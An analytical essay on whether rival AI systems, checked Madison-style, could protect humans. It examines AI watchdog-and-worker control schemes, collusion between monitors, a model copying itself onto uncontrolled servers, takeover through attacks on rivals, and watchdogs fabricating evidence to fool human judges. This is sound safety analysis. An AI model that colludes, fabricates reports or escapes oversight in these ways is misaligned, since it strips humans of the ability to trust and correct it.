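# Whether setting ambitious AI systems against one another can keep humans safe

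## The proposal and the ideas it borrows from Madison

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose to protect people from very capable AI systems by building more than one and giving each a reason to watch and resist the others. They hope that no single system could then do great harm unopposed, even if nobody knew how to make any one of them trustworthy. They borrow the idea from constitutional government, in which the branches check one another. James Madison gave the best-known defence of that arrangement in newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788, which argued for the draft constitution of the United States.

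In a simple example, three AI systems of about equal ability, A, B and C, come from different developers. Each does paid work for its own customers and can inspect much of what the other two do. A reports that B has copied itself onto servers that B's developer does not control. Human investigators confirm the report, cut B's computing power and give A part of what they took. All three systems then have evidence that a system can gain computing power by reporting a hidden copy and lose it by making one.

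The novelist David Brin described rewards of this sort in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul* in 2023. An AI system whose whistle-blowing stops something bad would get more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. He reasoned that human regulators will soon be too slow to catch a cheating AI system and that only other AI systems could keep pace, but he admitted he did not know whether the scheme would work. Extra computing power rewards only a system that has some use for it, so the scheme relies on A wanting more than it has.

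### Why Madison distrusted written limits

Most of the American states had relied on written constitutions to limit what each branch of government could do. In *The Federalist Papers No. 48*, published on 1 February 1788, Madison called such limits "parchment barriers" and gave two cases in which they had failed.

Virginia's constitution required the three branches to stay separate, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some depended on it to keep their posts. No one was in a position to resist when the legislature began to decide matters that belonged to the courts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state whom Madison quoted at length, wrote that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. Pennsylvania's constitution set up a Council of Censors to check whether each branch had kept within its powers, but the legislature still broke the rules.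 When the council met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

Madison also explained why the legislature in particular was able to encroach on the other branches. It controlled the money, and its powers were so broad and loosely defined that it could disguise an encroachment as an ordinary measure. A governor or judge had a narrower office, so people would notice at once if he overstepped it. In much the same way, an AI system with the job of "keeping the network safe" has far more room to expand its power unnoticed than one with the job of checking signatures on software updates.

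### How Federalist No. 51 is meant to work

In *The Federalist Papers No. 51*, which appeared five days later, Madison argued that, in addition to written limits, each branch must start with a will of its own. Its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches, and they should not depend on another branch for their pay. He allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because they need special qualifications and partly because their permanent tenure soon removes any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

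Each branch then needs what he called "constitutional means", which are legal powers to block or punish another branch. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each house. Congress can also impeach the president. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, contrasts this with a "pure" separation, in which each branch would perform only its own function. The American system departed from the pure form deliberately, because a branch with no power over the others could not stop them from encroaching.

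Legal powers are useless if the official who holds them doesn't want to use them, so Madison added "personal motives". He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that the interest of the person must be connected with the constitutional rights of the office, so that private interest could serve as "a sentinel over the public rights". Suppose that Congress passes a bill that moves one of the president's powers to a congressional committee. The president's influence and reputation rest on that power, so even a president who cares nothing for liberty has a reason to veto the bill, and the public is protected as a by-product.

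The same ambition that leads a president to defend the presidency could lead a president to take over the courts, and Madison relied on the judges and Congress to resist. (Whether anyone could build an AI system that defends its own office without trying to take over others is a separate question.) The branches must therefore be strong enough to hold one another off, and Madison wanted each one's defences to match the danger of attack. He did not think they could be equally strong, because the legislature predominates in a republic. His remedy was to split the legislature into two houses, chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. He worried, though, that a president with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. Anyone who set AI systems against each other would also have to balance their strengths, which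 would be harder because an upgrade can change a system's strength overnight.

Madison saw all of this as a second line of defence. He called dependence on the people "the primary control on the government" and described the rivalry of the branches as one of the "auxiliary precautions" that experience had shown to be necessary. He and his co-authors did not think office-holders were wholly bad. *The Classic Concept* quotes another of the essays, No. 55, which describes a "degree of depravity" in people alongside qualities that deserve some esteem and confidence. Rival interests were meant to compensate for good motives that were present but insufficient.

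For AI systems, the counterpart of the voters is whatever power humans keep to switch the systems off, retrain them or withhold what they need. While humans have that power, rivalry between AI systems can be an extra precaution, much as in Madison's design. If they lose that power, rivalry is the only safeguard left, and Federalist No. 51 gives no reason to believe it would be enough.

Near the end of the essay, Madison does explain why the strong would protect the weak. He argues that even the stronger parties, unsure how long their strength will last, come to want a government that protects everyone. The argument depends on that uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the corresponding problem for bargains between humans and AI systems. Two parties that can each destroy the other have reason to compromise, but the reason weakens once one of them can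 win with high certainty, and strong imbalances between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker side. Rival AI systems might well be unsure of their strength relative to each other, but it is much less clear that they would be unsure of their strength relative to humans.

### Terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with what humans want of it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares having a goal to the way a chess program "aims" at checkmate, by calculating and planning toward it. The word "goal" in this sense doesn't imply inner experience. The fear is that developers who train systems by trial and error will give them aims that nobody intended, and that the systems will deceive or overpower people where this helps to achieve those aims.

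Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from control. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful for reaching them. For example, a system that runs a factory and one that proves theorems would both get further with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. If the claim is right, an AI system could seek power even if its designer didn't make power one of its goals.

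A singleton is a single decision-maker, human or AI, with effective control of the world. In a multipolar world, several AI systems of roughly similar power coexist. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses "unipolar" for the outcome in which one superintelligence shapes the future alone.

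Checks and balances are an arrangement in which each holder of power has the means and the motive to resist encroachment by the others. Collusion is cooperation, at the expense of humans, between AI systems whose designers intended them to check each other. It is the most direct way for such a scheme to fail. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) observes that the American constitution itself works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AI systems are likely to have better tools for cooperating with each other than humans have. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's.)

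### A fallback and a deliberate programme

The same description covers two different plans. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an essay that predicts such rivals would conspire against humans, mentions both in its opening lines. In the first, no laboratory has a significant lead, the world already contains many AGIs of similar ability, and nobody has settled whether they are aligned. In the second, a laboratory with a significant lead deliberately creates several AGIs at once as a safety strategy.

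Playing existing systems off against each other is a fallback for when the danger is already there. Exploiting the hostility between the systems only has to work out better for humans than leaving it alone. Even a method that worked one time in five might be worth trying, provided that it did not make matters worse.

A deliberate programme to create rival AI systems needs a stronger justification, because it adds systems to the world that somebody could have chosen not to build. Its defenders must show that several rivals are better than a single carefully aligned system, better than several systems with no ambitions, and better than waiting. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* sketches such a programme, in which separate organisations independently develop and train several extremely powerful AI "guardians". The guardians monitor each other, and significant actions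 need the agreement of more than one. The paper's author is not confident that this would work. According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* is far more hopeful and expects a variety of AI systems to reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

People often use arguments for the fallback to support the programme, but those arguments do not transfer so easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge that multipolar outcomes are probably safer for humanity than unipolar ones, and they recommend steps in that direction. But they define an AGI as a system that is strategic and power-seeking, and they acknowledge that their models leave out the option of never developing such systems. They therefore compare one power-seeking AGI with many, while someone deciding whether to build power-seeking rivals at all needs a comparison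 with having none.

Brin's position combines parts of the two plans. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) wrote that people usually picture AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or one monolithic "skynet", and that all three lead to disaster. He doubts that any moratorium would slow development, so he assumes that powerful systems will exist, which is the premise of the fallback. But he also recommends making rivals, by pushing these systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength who compete for rewards.

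Madison's ideas have inspired other plans too. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat AI as a fourth actor in society and want people, the state and enterprises to balance it, so that the main counterweights to AI are human institutions. *AgentCity* (2026) divides the government of a population of AI agents into three branches. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, calls for experiments that place matched populations of agents under different institutions. These plans bear on how to build checks, but they do not settle the main question here, which is whether to deliberately create ambitious AI systems as adversaries for one another.

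### Two objections and the designer's choices

The first objection is that these checks need AI systems that seek power, since a system indifferent to power has no stake in resisting a rival, and power-seeking AI is the danger the checks are meant to contain. The second is that the winner of a contest between AI systems has little reason to protect bystanders. Matuschak (2023), in *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, saw no particular reason why a balance of power among competing AI systems should benefit humans or prevent their destruction.

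Someone who wants to design such a scheme, or to judge one, has to make a series of choices, and a bad answer early on can make the later ones pointless:

1. Whether to have several powerful AI systems at all, instead of one or none.
2. How to set them up: who builds each system, what it can see of the others, what it can do to them, and what it earns by doing so.
3. What the systems must want. The candidates are open-ended power, the powers of one limited office, or nothing that deserves the name of ambition.
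4. How to keep them from making a deal with each other, and how to test that they really do check one another before anybody's safety depends on it.
5. Why a system that has beaten its rival would go on protecting humans, and how much concern for human welfare it must have had from the beginning.
6. Who enforces the rules among the competitors. An enforcer too weak to restrain them is another parchment barrier, and one strong enough to restrain them all may itself be the singleton that the scheme was there to prevent.

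## Deciding whether several AI systems are safer than one

Most of the case for having several powerful AI systems rests on the dangers of relying on one. If a single system controls everything and its goals are wrong, or someone steals or tampers with it, no system of comparable strength could correct the problem. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of paying more attention to worlds with many systems, adds that a central project would attract attackers and extortionists. A single organisation would probably also put less effort into looking for deception in its own system than many organisations would together.

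A project about to gain permanent control over everyone will also attract people who want that control, and the ruthless ones tend to win the struggle inside it. A rival nuclear power might attack the project before it succeeds. Both dangers remain even if the system does exactly what its owners want.

Having several systems may also give developers a chance to learn from their mistakes. Developers learned to make today's language models follow instructions reasonably well by trial and error on weaker models, and hardly anyone in 2015 could have specified the method in advance. If no single system can take over, a developer whose first powerful system turns out badly can build a better one. But this is a stronger argument for making many attempts than for having rival systems. One careful developer could also build a series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, and study each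 before building the next. People can learn from early failures only if those failures are visible and survivable, and spreading the systems among many owners doesn't guarantee either.

Weaker AI systems could also form a coalition against a stronger one. In strategy games with several human players, someone who gets ahead early can use the extra land and income to get further ahead, but the others usually notice and combine. Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and three others have 20 each. The leader can defeat any one of them but loses to all three together. If it doubles its strength before they agree to act, it outweighs them by 80 to 60. A coalition can therefore stop the leader only if the leader grows slowly enough for the others to see the threat and organise. Internal quarrels and slow communication also weakened human empires considerably, and AI systems might be able to grow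 much larger before anything comparable held them back. In the games, the alliances often settle into two evenly matched blocs that fight until the end, which is better for the players than elimination but doesn't help anyone else on the map.

### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their preference for several systems with a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of superintelligences survives instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned, by the law of large numbers. They think humanity's prospects are better in the second case, because it will have some advocates.

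However, the expected amount of aligned power is the same in both worlds, because a one-in-ten chance of all the power averages out to a tenth of it. The crowded world is better only if a tenth of the power secures much more than a tenth of what matters to humans. It might, if keeping humans alive takes few resources and the other systems have no strong reason to prevent it. It would secure nothing if the systems with the other nine-tenths could kill everyone regardless. The thought experiment therefore assumes that a small aligned bloc has enough power to protect humans.

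The law of large numbers also helps only when there are many systems. If each system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, the chance that none of five is aligned is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and it takes 22 systems to bring that chance below ten per cent. These figures hold only if the systems are independent, and developers who use similar data and methods will probably make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, every system is aligned or none is, and the chance of having an aligned one is one in ten however many they build. A more varied population would reduce this danger, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that variety also makes it harder to align all the systems by the same method. They also mention that aligned systems may be slightly less capable because alignment adds constraints, in which case a tenth of the systems would hold less than a tenth of the power.

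### When the first system can eliminate the others

All of this assumes that several systems survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the lag-attack-defence model to work out when that would happen. The simplest version has two AGIs. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends once it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. The system that starts first attacks as soon as it can, and the other defends itself as soon as it can.

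Let T be the length of takeoff, which is the same for both systems. Let A be the time that an attack takes, D the time that a defence takes, and L the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of its rival's. The leader can attack at time T + A. The rival has its defence ready at L + T + D. The leader ends up alone if its attack comes first, which means that

A < L + D.

T is on both sides and cancels, so a slow takeoff doesn't help the rival unless it also changes one of the other times. The rival loses if the lag alone is longer than the attack, because the attack arrives before the rival has finished takeoff. It also loses if defence takes longer than attack, even if both systems started together.

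Nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed and calculate the probability that L + D − A is greater than zero. They give two cases without stating a unit, but the times can naturally be read as days. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how uncertain each time is.

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Average of L + D − A | Probability that one system ends up alone |
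|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | almost 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | about 0.003 |

If the three times are independent, the standard deviation of L + D − A is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For the long lag this is √11, or about 3.3, so the average of 57 is 17 standard deviations above zero and the rival has practically no chance. For the short lag it is √19, or about 4.4, so the average is 2.75 standard deviations below zero. If L + D − A is normally distributed, it will then be above zero about three times in a thousand.

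Defence takes three days in both cases, so the difference comes from the lag and the attack time together. If the lag were 15 days and the attack still took six, the leader would still win almost every time. A rival that needs three days to defend itself against a six-day attack must be less than three days behind.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several AI systems, but they tentatively argue that attacks will be quicker than both defences and the lag, which would leave only one system. They draw on work in cybersecurity. Suppose that a computer system has 100 flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in, and that the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. But if the defender spends enough to find and repair all 100, the attacker has nothing left to find. So attackers have the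 advantage when both sides spend little, but defenders may gain it when both spend a lot.

A leader that can attack may still decide against it. In a more elaborate version of the model, the leader compares the values of winning, failing and leaving its rival alone. Suppose these are 100, 30 and 40. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in seven. If retaliation or the loss of trade lowers the value of failing to −200, the chance must be above 80 per cent. Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the leader must divide its resources to beat them all. Uncertainty about who is ahead has the same effect, since a system that may be behind has more reason to defend itself. But these versions of the model assume that the systems meet only once and do not bargain.

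### How close the leading developers are

Of the three times, only the lag has much data, and that data is indirect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. The lead has passed between companies less often than that, because some companies overtook their own models. For example, OpenAI's o1 comes directly after OpenAI's o1-mini in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models.

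In Epoch AI's figures from late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the four companies were perhaps three or four months apart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models, slightly more than in Epoch AI's October 2025 measurement. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

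The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. In cyber capabilities, which matter most for attacks between AI systems, Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months.

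A four-month lag is short by commercial standards, but in the lag-attack-defence model it is too long to be reassuring. Four months is about 120 days, so if a defence takes three days, the rival survives only if an attack takes more than 123 days. Even a one-month lag is five times as long as the six-day attack.

Scores of this kind don't measure how long an attack or a defence would take. They mostly describe systems that developers have released, and a developer may have a much stronger one in-house. They also combine many abilities into one number, whereas the lag in the model depends on when each system becomes able to disable a rival or protect itself.

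Work on software flaws comes a little closer to a contest between AI systems. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attack was faster than defence, even though the defenders had found the flaws first, because updates take time to reach people. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by letting partner organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before the model's public release. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before the release. Neither case involved one AI system trying to disable another that could fight back.

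### More systems, more chances of a bad one

The simplest objection to having several systems is that each additional one raises the chance that at least one is unsafe. Suppose that each system is safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that one unsafe system is enough to kill everyone. The probability that ten systems are all safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, compared with 0.9 for a single system.

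This objection reverses the ten-per-cent thought experiment, in which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on the good systems to save people from the bad ones. Its premise is that the good systems can't do this.

| Chance that each system is aligned | Number of systems | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that all are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | almost 0 |
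| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 10 | almost 100% | 35% |

The truth could easily lie between these extremes. Suppose there are three equally strong systems and humans survive if at least two are aligned. Having three systems instead of one raises the chance of survival from 90 to 97 per cent if each is 90 per cent likely to be aligned, but lowers it from 10 to 3 per cent if each is only 10 per cent likely to be. Under this rule, three systems are safer than one only when each is more likely than not to be aligned, whereas the thought experiment assumes that each is probably misaligned.

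One reply to the objection is that the probabilities can change from one system to the next. If a laboratory found convincing evidence that ordinary training produces deceptive systems, every other laboratory would have reason to look for the same problem. A laboratory that solved the problem could share its method, although companies do not readily give valuable methods to competitors. One good developer might therefore improve the odds for all of them. The reply is more convincing for the next few years, while a bad system is still weak enough for people to survive it, than for a time when such a system could design weapons that nobody can stop.

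Another reply is that several developers already exist, so nobody can choose to have only one system. Most people who might design a scheme of checks can't make that choice, but they can still choose whether to add another developer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves accept part of the objection. They write that more AGI projects would shorten the lag, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking systems and to find and disable such systems before they do damage. They conclude that adding projects may not improve safety overall.

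### Wars and the pressure of competition

Several AI systems could also fight a long and inconclusive war, with humans as civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a single system. The risk from rivalry would accumulate. If humans had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, their chance of surviving 45 years would be just under ten per cent, which is no better than the gamble on one system in the thought experiment. The usual reply is that war would harm the AI systems too, so they would have reason to avoid it. The annual risk might then fall as each system learned what the others would tolerate, and if it fell fast enough, the total risk would stay small. However, systems that avoid war by making a deal with each other may exclude humans from the deal.

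Competition between AI systems can harm humans even if the systems never fight. A system that spends part of its income on human welfare has less to invest in its own growth than one that spends nothing on it. If two systems begin with equal resources, and one grows by nine per cent a year while the other grows by ten because it ignores humans, theLatter will have about 71 per cent of their combined resources after a century. In an economy run by AI, this might happen much sooner. Systems that began with good values might also drop them to keep up.

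A patient system could avoid this disadvantage by investing as heavily as its rivals now and devoting resources to humans later, when growth has slowed. That would preserve its share but do little for people who need food or protection in the meantime. Rules that made every system contribute to human welfare would also remove the disadvantage, if somebody could enforce them. A singleton has no competitors, so it doesn't face this pressure, although its values could still change for other reasons.

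### Redundancy inside a single system

Yudkowsky (2004) argued that safety in numbers doesn't require separate systems. *Re: One or more AIs??*, his mailing-list post, reproduces a letter he wrote in May 2003. He was answering Mark Waser, who had imagined an AI system that adopts what looks like an improvement to its goals but turns out to be catastrophic in circumstances nobody foresaw. Three other friendly systems, which haven't made the change, outvote it and get it to reverse the change.

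Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to messengers. A human runner fails to deliver a message if the knees, the heart, the stomach or another necessary part fails, so people who depend on runners learn to send more than one with an urgent message. But imagine that two runners could merge into one with a spare of every part. If three parts fail with probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃, a single runner succeeds with probability (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃), and the merged runner with probability (1 − P₁²)(1 − P₂²)(1 − P₃²).

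If a runner has three parts that each fail one time in ten, a lone runner gets through 73 per cent of the time. With two separate runners, at least one gets through 93 per cent of the time, while a merged runner with two copies of each part gets through 97 per cent of the time. Two separate runners can both fail because one has bad knees and the other a bad heart, but the merged runner fails only if both copies of the same part do. Yudkowsky thought that people distrust a single AI system because humans can't merge and have only ever known safety in groups. He also argued that making AI systems value people for their own sake is the same problem whether there is one system or a thousand.

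The mathematics is right, but it applies only to accidental failures that happen independently. If a system has a badly chosen goal, a spare copy will have the same goal. Separate developers might choose different bad goals, but that helps only if one developer's system can catch what another's gets wrong. In principle, a single system could also contain parts designed by different teams, and Waser said he would count a system with strong enough internal partitions as several systems.

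The dispute is partly about words, but it also matters who controls the partitions. Whoever runs a single system may be able to remove them, and so may the system itself if it gets free. Separate owners, computers and legal powers are harder to merge without anyone noticing. Madison wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own for a similar reason. Yudkowsky's merged runner is the better design if accidents are the main danger, but separation matters more if the danger is a corrupt owner or a system that rewrites its own safeguards.

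### Attack and defence

The safety of having several AI systems depends above all on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or harder it is to attack than to defend with the same resources. The balance between two AI systems can differ from the balance between AI systems and humans.

If an AI system can disable its rivals before they can protect themselves, only one system will soon remain. That system may be less likely to be aligned than one built without rivals, because the contest favours whichever system is most willing to strike first.

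If AI systems can defend themselves well, several may last, but that doesn't mean anyone can defend the humans. An AI system can keep copies of itself in many places and restore one after an attack, but people killed by an engineered disease can't be restored. Threats against a few officials or their families might also be enough to take control of a government. The AI systems could therefore be quite safe from one another while any one of them could kill every human. In that case, the objection that more systems mean more chances of a bad one is correct, and a few systems that people have inspected very carefully are safer than many that are mostly aligned.

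The case for several systems is good when defence has the advantage in both respects. Aligned systems and human institutions could then contain a misaligned system, much as societies live with a minority of criminals. If a small aligned minority can protect people, several systems may be safer even when alignment is rare, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope. If protection takes an aligned majority, developers must usually be able to produce aligned systems, and their failures to do so must not all have the same cause.

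People can partly influence this balance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defence a head start, for example with software that finds and repairs flaws automatically. This would help a lagging system survive and make it harder for a misaligned system to disempower people, so it is useful even to someone who would prefer a single system. The drawback is that the same defences would protect a misaligned system from an aligned one trying to shut it down.

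## Setting up the rivals: the published designs

AI systems of similar strength have no reason to watch one another unless somebody gives them one. The published designs differ in how they create that reason and in who judges the accusations the systems make against each other.

### Brin's registered individuals

An accusation is useless if nobody can tell which system it is about. A program can run as thousands of copies, and the copy that misbehaved may be gone by the time anyone looks. Brin therefore starts by proposing, in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, that every AI system above a certain level of ability should keep a "Soul Kernel" in a particular piece of computer memory at a known physical place. Most of the system's work could happen elsewhere, but the kernel would prove its identity, as a driving licence does for a driver. Brin prefers hardware to an identity code because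 codes can be faked, and he worries that AI systems might find flaws in a blockchain register that humans believe to be secure.

The scheme would then work like this:

1. The owner of a computer agrees to host a system's kernel. Weaker systems don't need a kernel, but a stronger system that has one must vouch for them.
2. People, companies and other AI systems query the kernel before they deal with a system, and they refuse to deal with one that can't be verified.
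3. Each system looks for bad behaviour by the others and denounces it. Nobody has to define bad behaviour in advance.
4. A successful report earns the system more computing power or physical resources.
5. The accused can lose its registration, either through a legal process or because its host disavows it. It must then find another trusted host or offer a revised version of itself. Otherwise it becomes an outlaw that nobody will trade with.

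Somebody has to decide whether a report is correct before anyone rewards the accuser or punishes the accused. Brin openly declines to describe the court that would decide this, although he agreed with a reader that competitive games need referees.

The host's power to disavow a system is also a weakness, because a system that can lose its registration this way has a strong reason not to expose misconduct by the host or the host's other AI systems. Madison tried to prevent this kind of dependence when he wrote that no branch should rely on another for its pay.

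Brin expects the refusal to do business to spread faster than any parliament could act. But a company that quietly kept trading with an outlaw might get its services cheaply, so the boycott would tempt people to cheat just as regulation does. It would also have little effect on a system that could steal the computing power it needed.

Brin wants the competitors to be about equally strong, yet his rewards make the successful ones stronger. If each successful report increased a system's computing power by 10 per cent, a system with ten successes would have 2.6 times its original computing power. To remedy this, Brin suggested allowing systems that grow and behave well to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones that can compete fairly. He called this part tricky and expected some system to try to flood the world with offspring. Splitting a system in two also doesn't reduce its strength if the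 halves keep working together.

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin argues that rival AI systems would see some advantage in allying with people, whose resources might tip the balance, and that one AI system would warn people about another's tricks. He admits that this sounds "iffy". Human resources can tip the balance only if the contest is close. A human contribution of 2 can decide the outcome between two blocs of AI systems with strengths of 50 and 50, but not between blocs with strengths of 60 and 40.

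### Does rivalry work so well among humans?

Brin's main evidence is that competition in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports has restrained powerful people, imperfectly but better than anything else has. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, where Hanson and Godwin also offer comparisons for AI, Brin compares it to lawyers, whom people already set against each other on their own behalf.

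An early critic, who had raised a similar idea in 2006 and thought it extremely important, objected that people badly misunderstand how checks and balances work in their own governments. Americans in particular, the critic said, assumed that democracy works everywhere, though nobody had collected the data to test this. The critic added that governments tend to decay into two-party systems, whereas a scheme for AI systems needs more than two competitors. Some apparent opponents might also profit from the contest itself. The critic's example was that lawyers in Congress pass laws that create more work for lawyers, which companies pay for, while most other people are exploited.

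The argument about parties is fairly weak, because the number of parties depends a good deal on voting rules that AI systems needn't share. The argument about lawyers is more troubling. The lawyers on both sides of a case can earn more if it drags on. Similarly, AI systems that earn computing power by exposing offences would earn nothing if there were none, so they might let small offences grow or even provoke them.

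Brin never claimed that human rivalry works perfectly. But a check that sometimes fails is easier to accept when failure means a fraud or a bad law than when it could mean human extinction.

### The Foresight Institute's market

In the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, the competitors are AI systems, people, companies and other institutions, all with different goals. They sell services to one another and may refuse any deal. An AI system earns whatever its customers will pay. Each customer, rather than a central judge, decides whom to hire and whether to hire them again. Much of this follows the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many services.

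A customer has several ways to keep an AI system honest. It can choose the system carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it can do, explain the request, reward good work and monitor the results. Each method covers some of the gaps in the others. For example, a hospital could give a system access only to patients' scans, but that wouldn't stop it from misusing them. The hospital must also consider what the system would gain by misusing the scans, and perhaps have a second system check a sample of its work. Developers could also let outside evaluators test their models through encrypted computation, which would reveal the results without revealing the model.

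Besides rivalry between institutions, the Foresight Institute borrows from the American constitution the idea of giving each official only the power the job requires. The framers accepted a slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. The institute likewise wants to avoid the worst outcomes with AI, and doubts that anyone could design the best one.

The Foresight Institute concludes that people needn't worry about the goals of AI systems, or about their drive to acquire resources, as long as they can satisfy that drive only through voluntary cooperation. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. To enforce it, the Institute relies on computer security that would hold however intelligent the attacker was, and on machines in the physical world that keep each other in check. If these fail, an AI system can take what it would otherwise have had to buy. The Institute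 also recognises that voluntary exchange could break down if one participant became nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Nothing in voluntary exchange stops a successful seller from growing to that size.

The Foresight Institute hopes that humans would still have something to trade, even if AI systems were better at everything. This hope rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that both sides can gain from trade if each specialises in what it does relatively well. But the principle doesn't guarantee anyone a living. If an AI system can do an hour of human work in one minute, on hardware that costs a dollar an hour to run, nobody needs to pay a person more than about two cents for that hour. The principle also holds only if the stronger side doesn't seize the weaker side's land and electricity.

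### An AI police force

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the clearest account of who reports to whom. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One such argument is that the system would lose too much if humans caught it misbehaving. Let p be the probability of being caught, and let U stand for how much the system values an outcome. It has no incentive to misbehave if

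U(behaving) > (1 − p) × U(getting away with it) + p × U(being caught).

In one version of the argument, developers train a system to care only about the next value of a number between 0 and 1. They set the number to 0.9 if the system behaves, raise it towards 1 if it also completes its task, and set it to 0 if they catch it attempting something unacceptable. The system can then gain at most 0.1 by misbehaving and may lose 0.9, so misbehaving is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent.

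The police force is meant to raise that chance. "Workers" do the ordinary tasks, while "watchdogs" monitor the workers and one another. A watchdog is rewarded if it convincingly shows that another system attempted something unacceptable, and punished if its report is invalid or unjustified. Human evaluators judge the reports.

Clymer and colleagues name two weaknesses. The design depends on evaluators being able to verify the accusations, and on watchdogs and workers not cooperating to get higher rewards. If a watchdog and a worker wanted the same outcome, the watchdog might also give up its reward to let the worker succeed. To make cooperation less likely, developers could train the systems so that their goals are probably uncorrelated. They could also set things up so that a catastrophe would require many systems to act together.

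### When a watchdog should report

Clymer and colleagues don't say how large the reward and the punishment should be. Suppose that a watchdog gains 1 if the judge upholds its report, loses 4 if the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for keeping quiet. If q is the probability that the judge will uphold the report, the watchdog's expected gain is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 4 = 5q − 4.

This is positive only if q is greater than 0.8. A watchdog that is 90 per cent sure the judge will agree expects to gain 0.5 and reports, while one that is 70 per cent sure expects to lose 0.5 and keeps quiet. In general, with a reward of R and a penalty of C, the watchdog expects to gain by reporting if q is greater than C / (R + C).

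An 80 per cent threshold might be sensible for minor offences, but people would want to hear about a possible biological weapon long before a watchdog was that sure. A penalty of about 0.05 would lower the threshold to 5 per cent. The evaluators would then have to investigate many false alarms, since 19 out of 20 reports made at that level of confidence would be wrong even if the judge never made a mistake.

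The rule has a deeper problem if the judge can be fooled. Because q is the chance that the judge will uphold a report, the rule rewards persuasive reports whether or not they are true. A watchdog might be certain that a worker is guilty but have evidence so technical that human evaluators would accept it only 75 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 4, it would lose 0.25 on average by telling the truth. Another watchdog that can fabricate evidence good enough to fool the evaluators 90 per cent of the time would gain an average of 0.5 from each lie.

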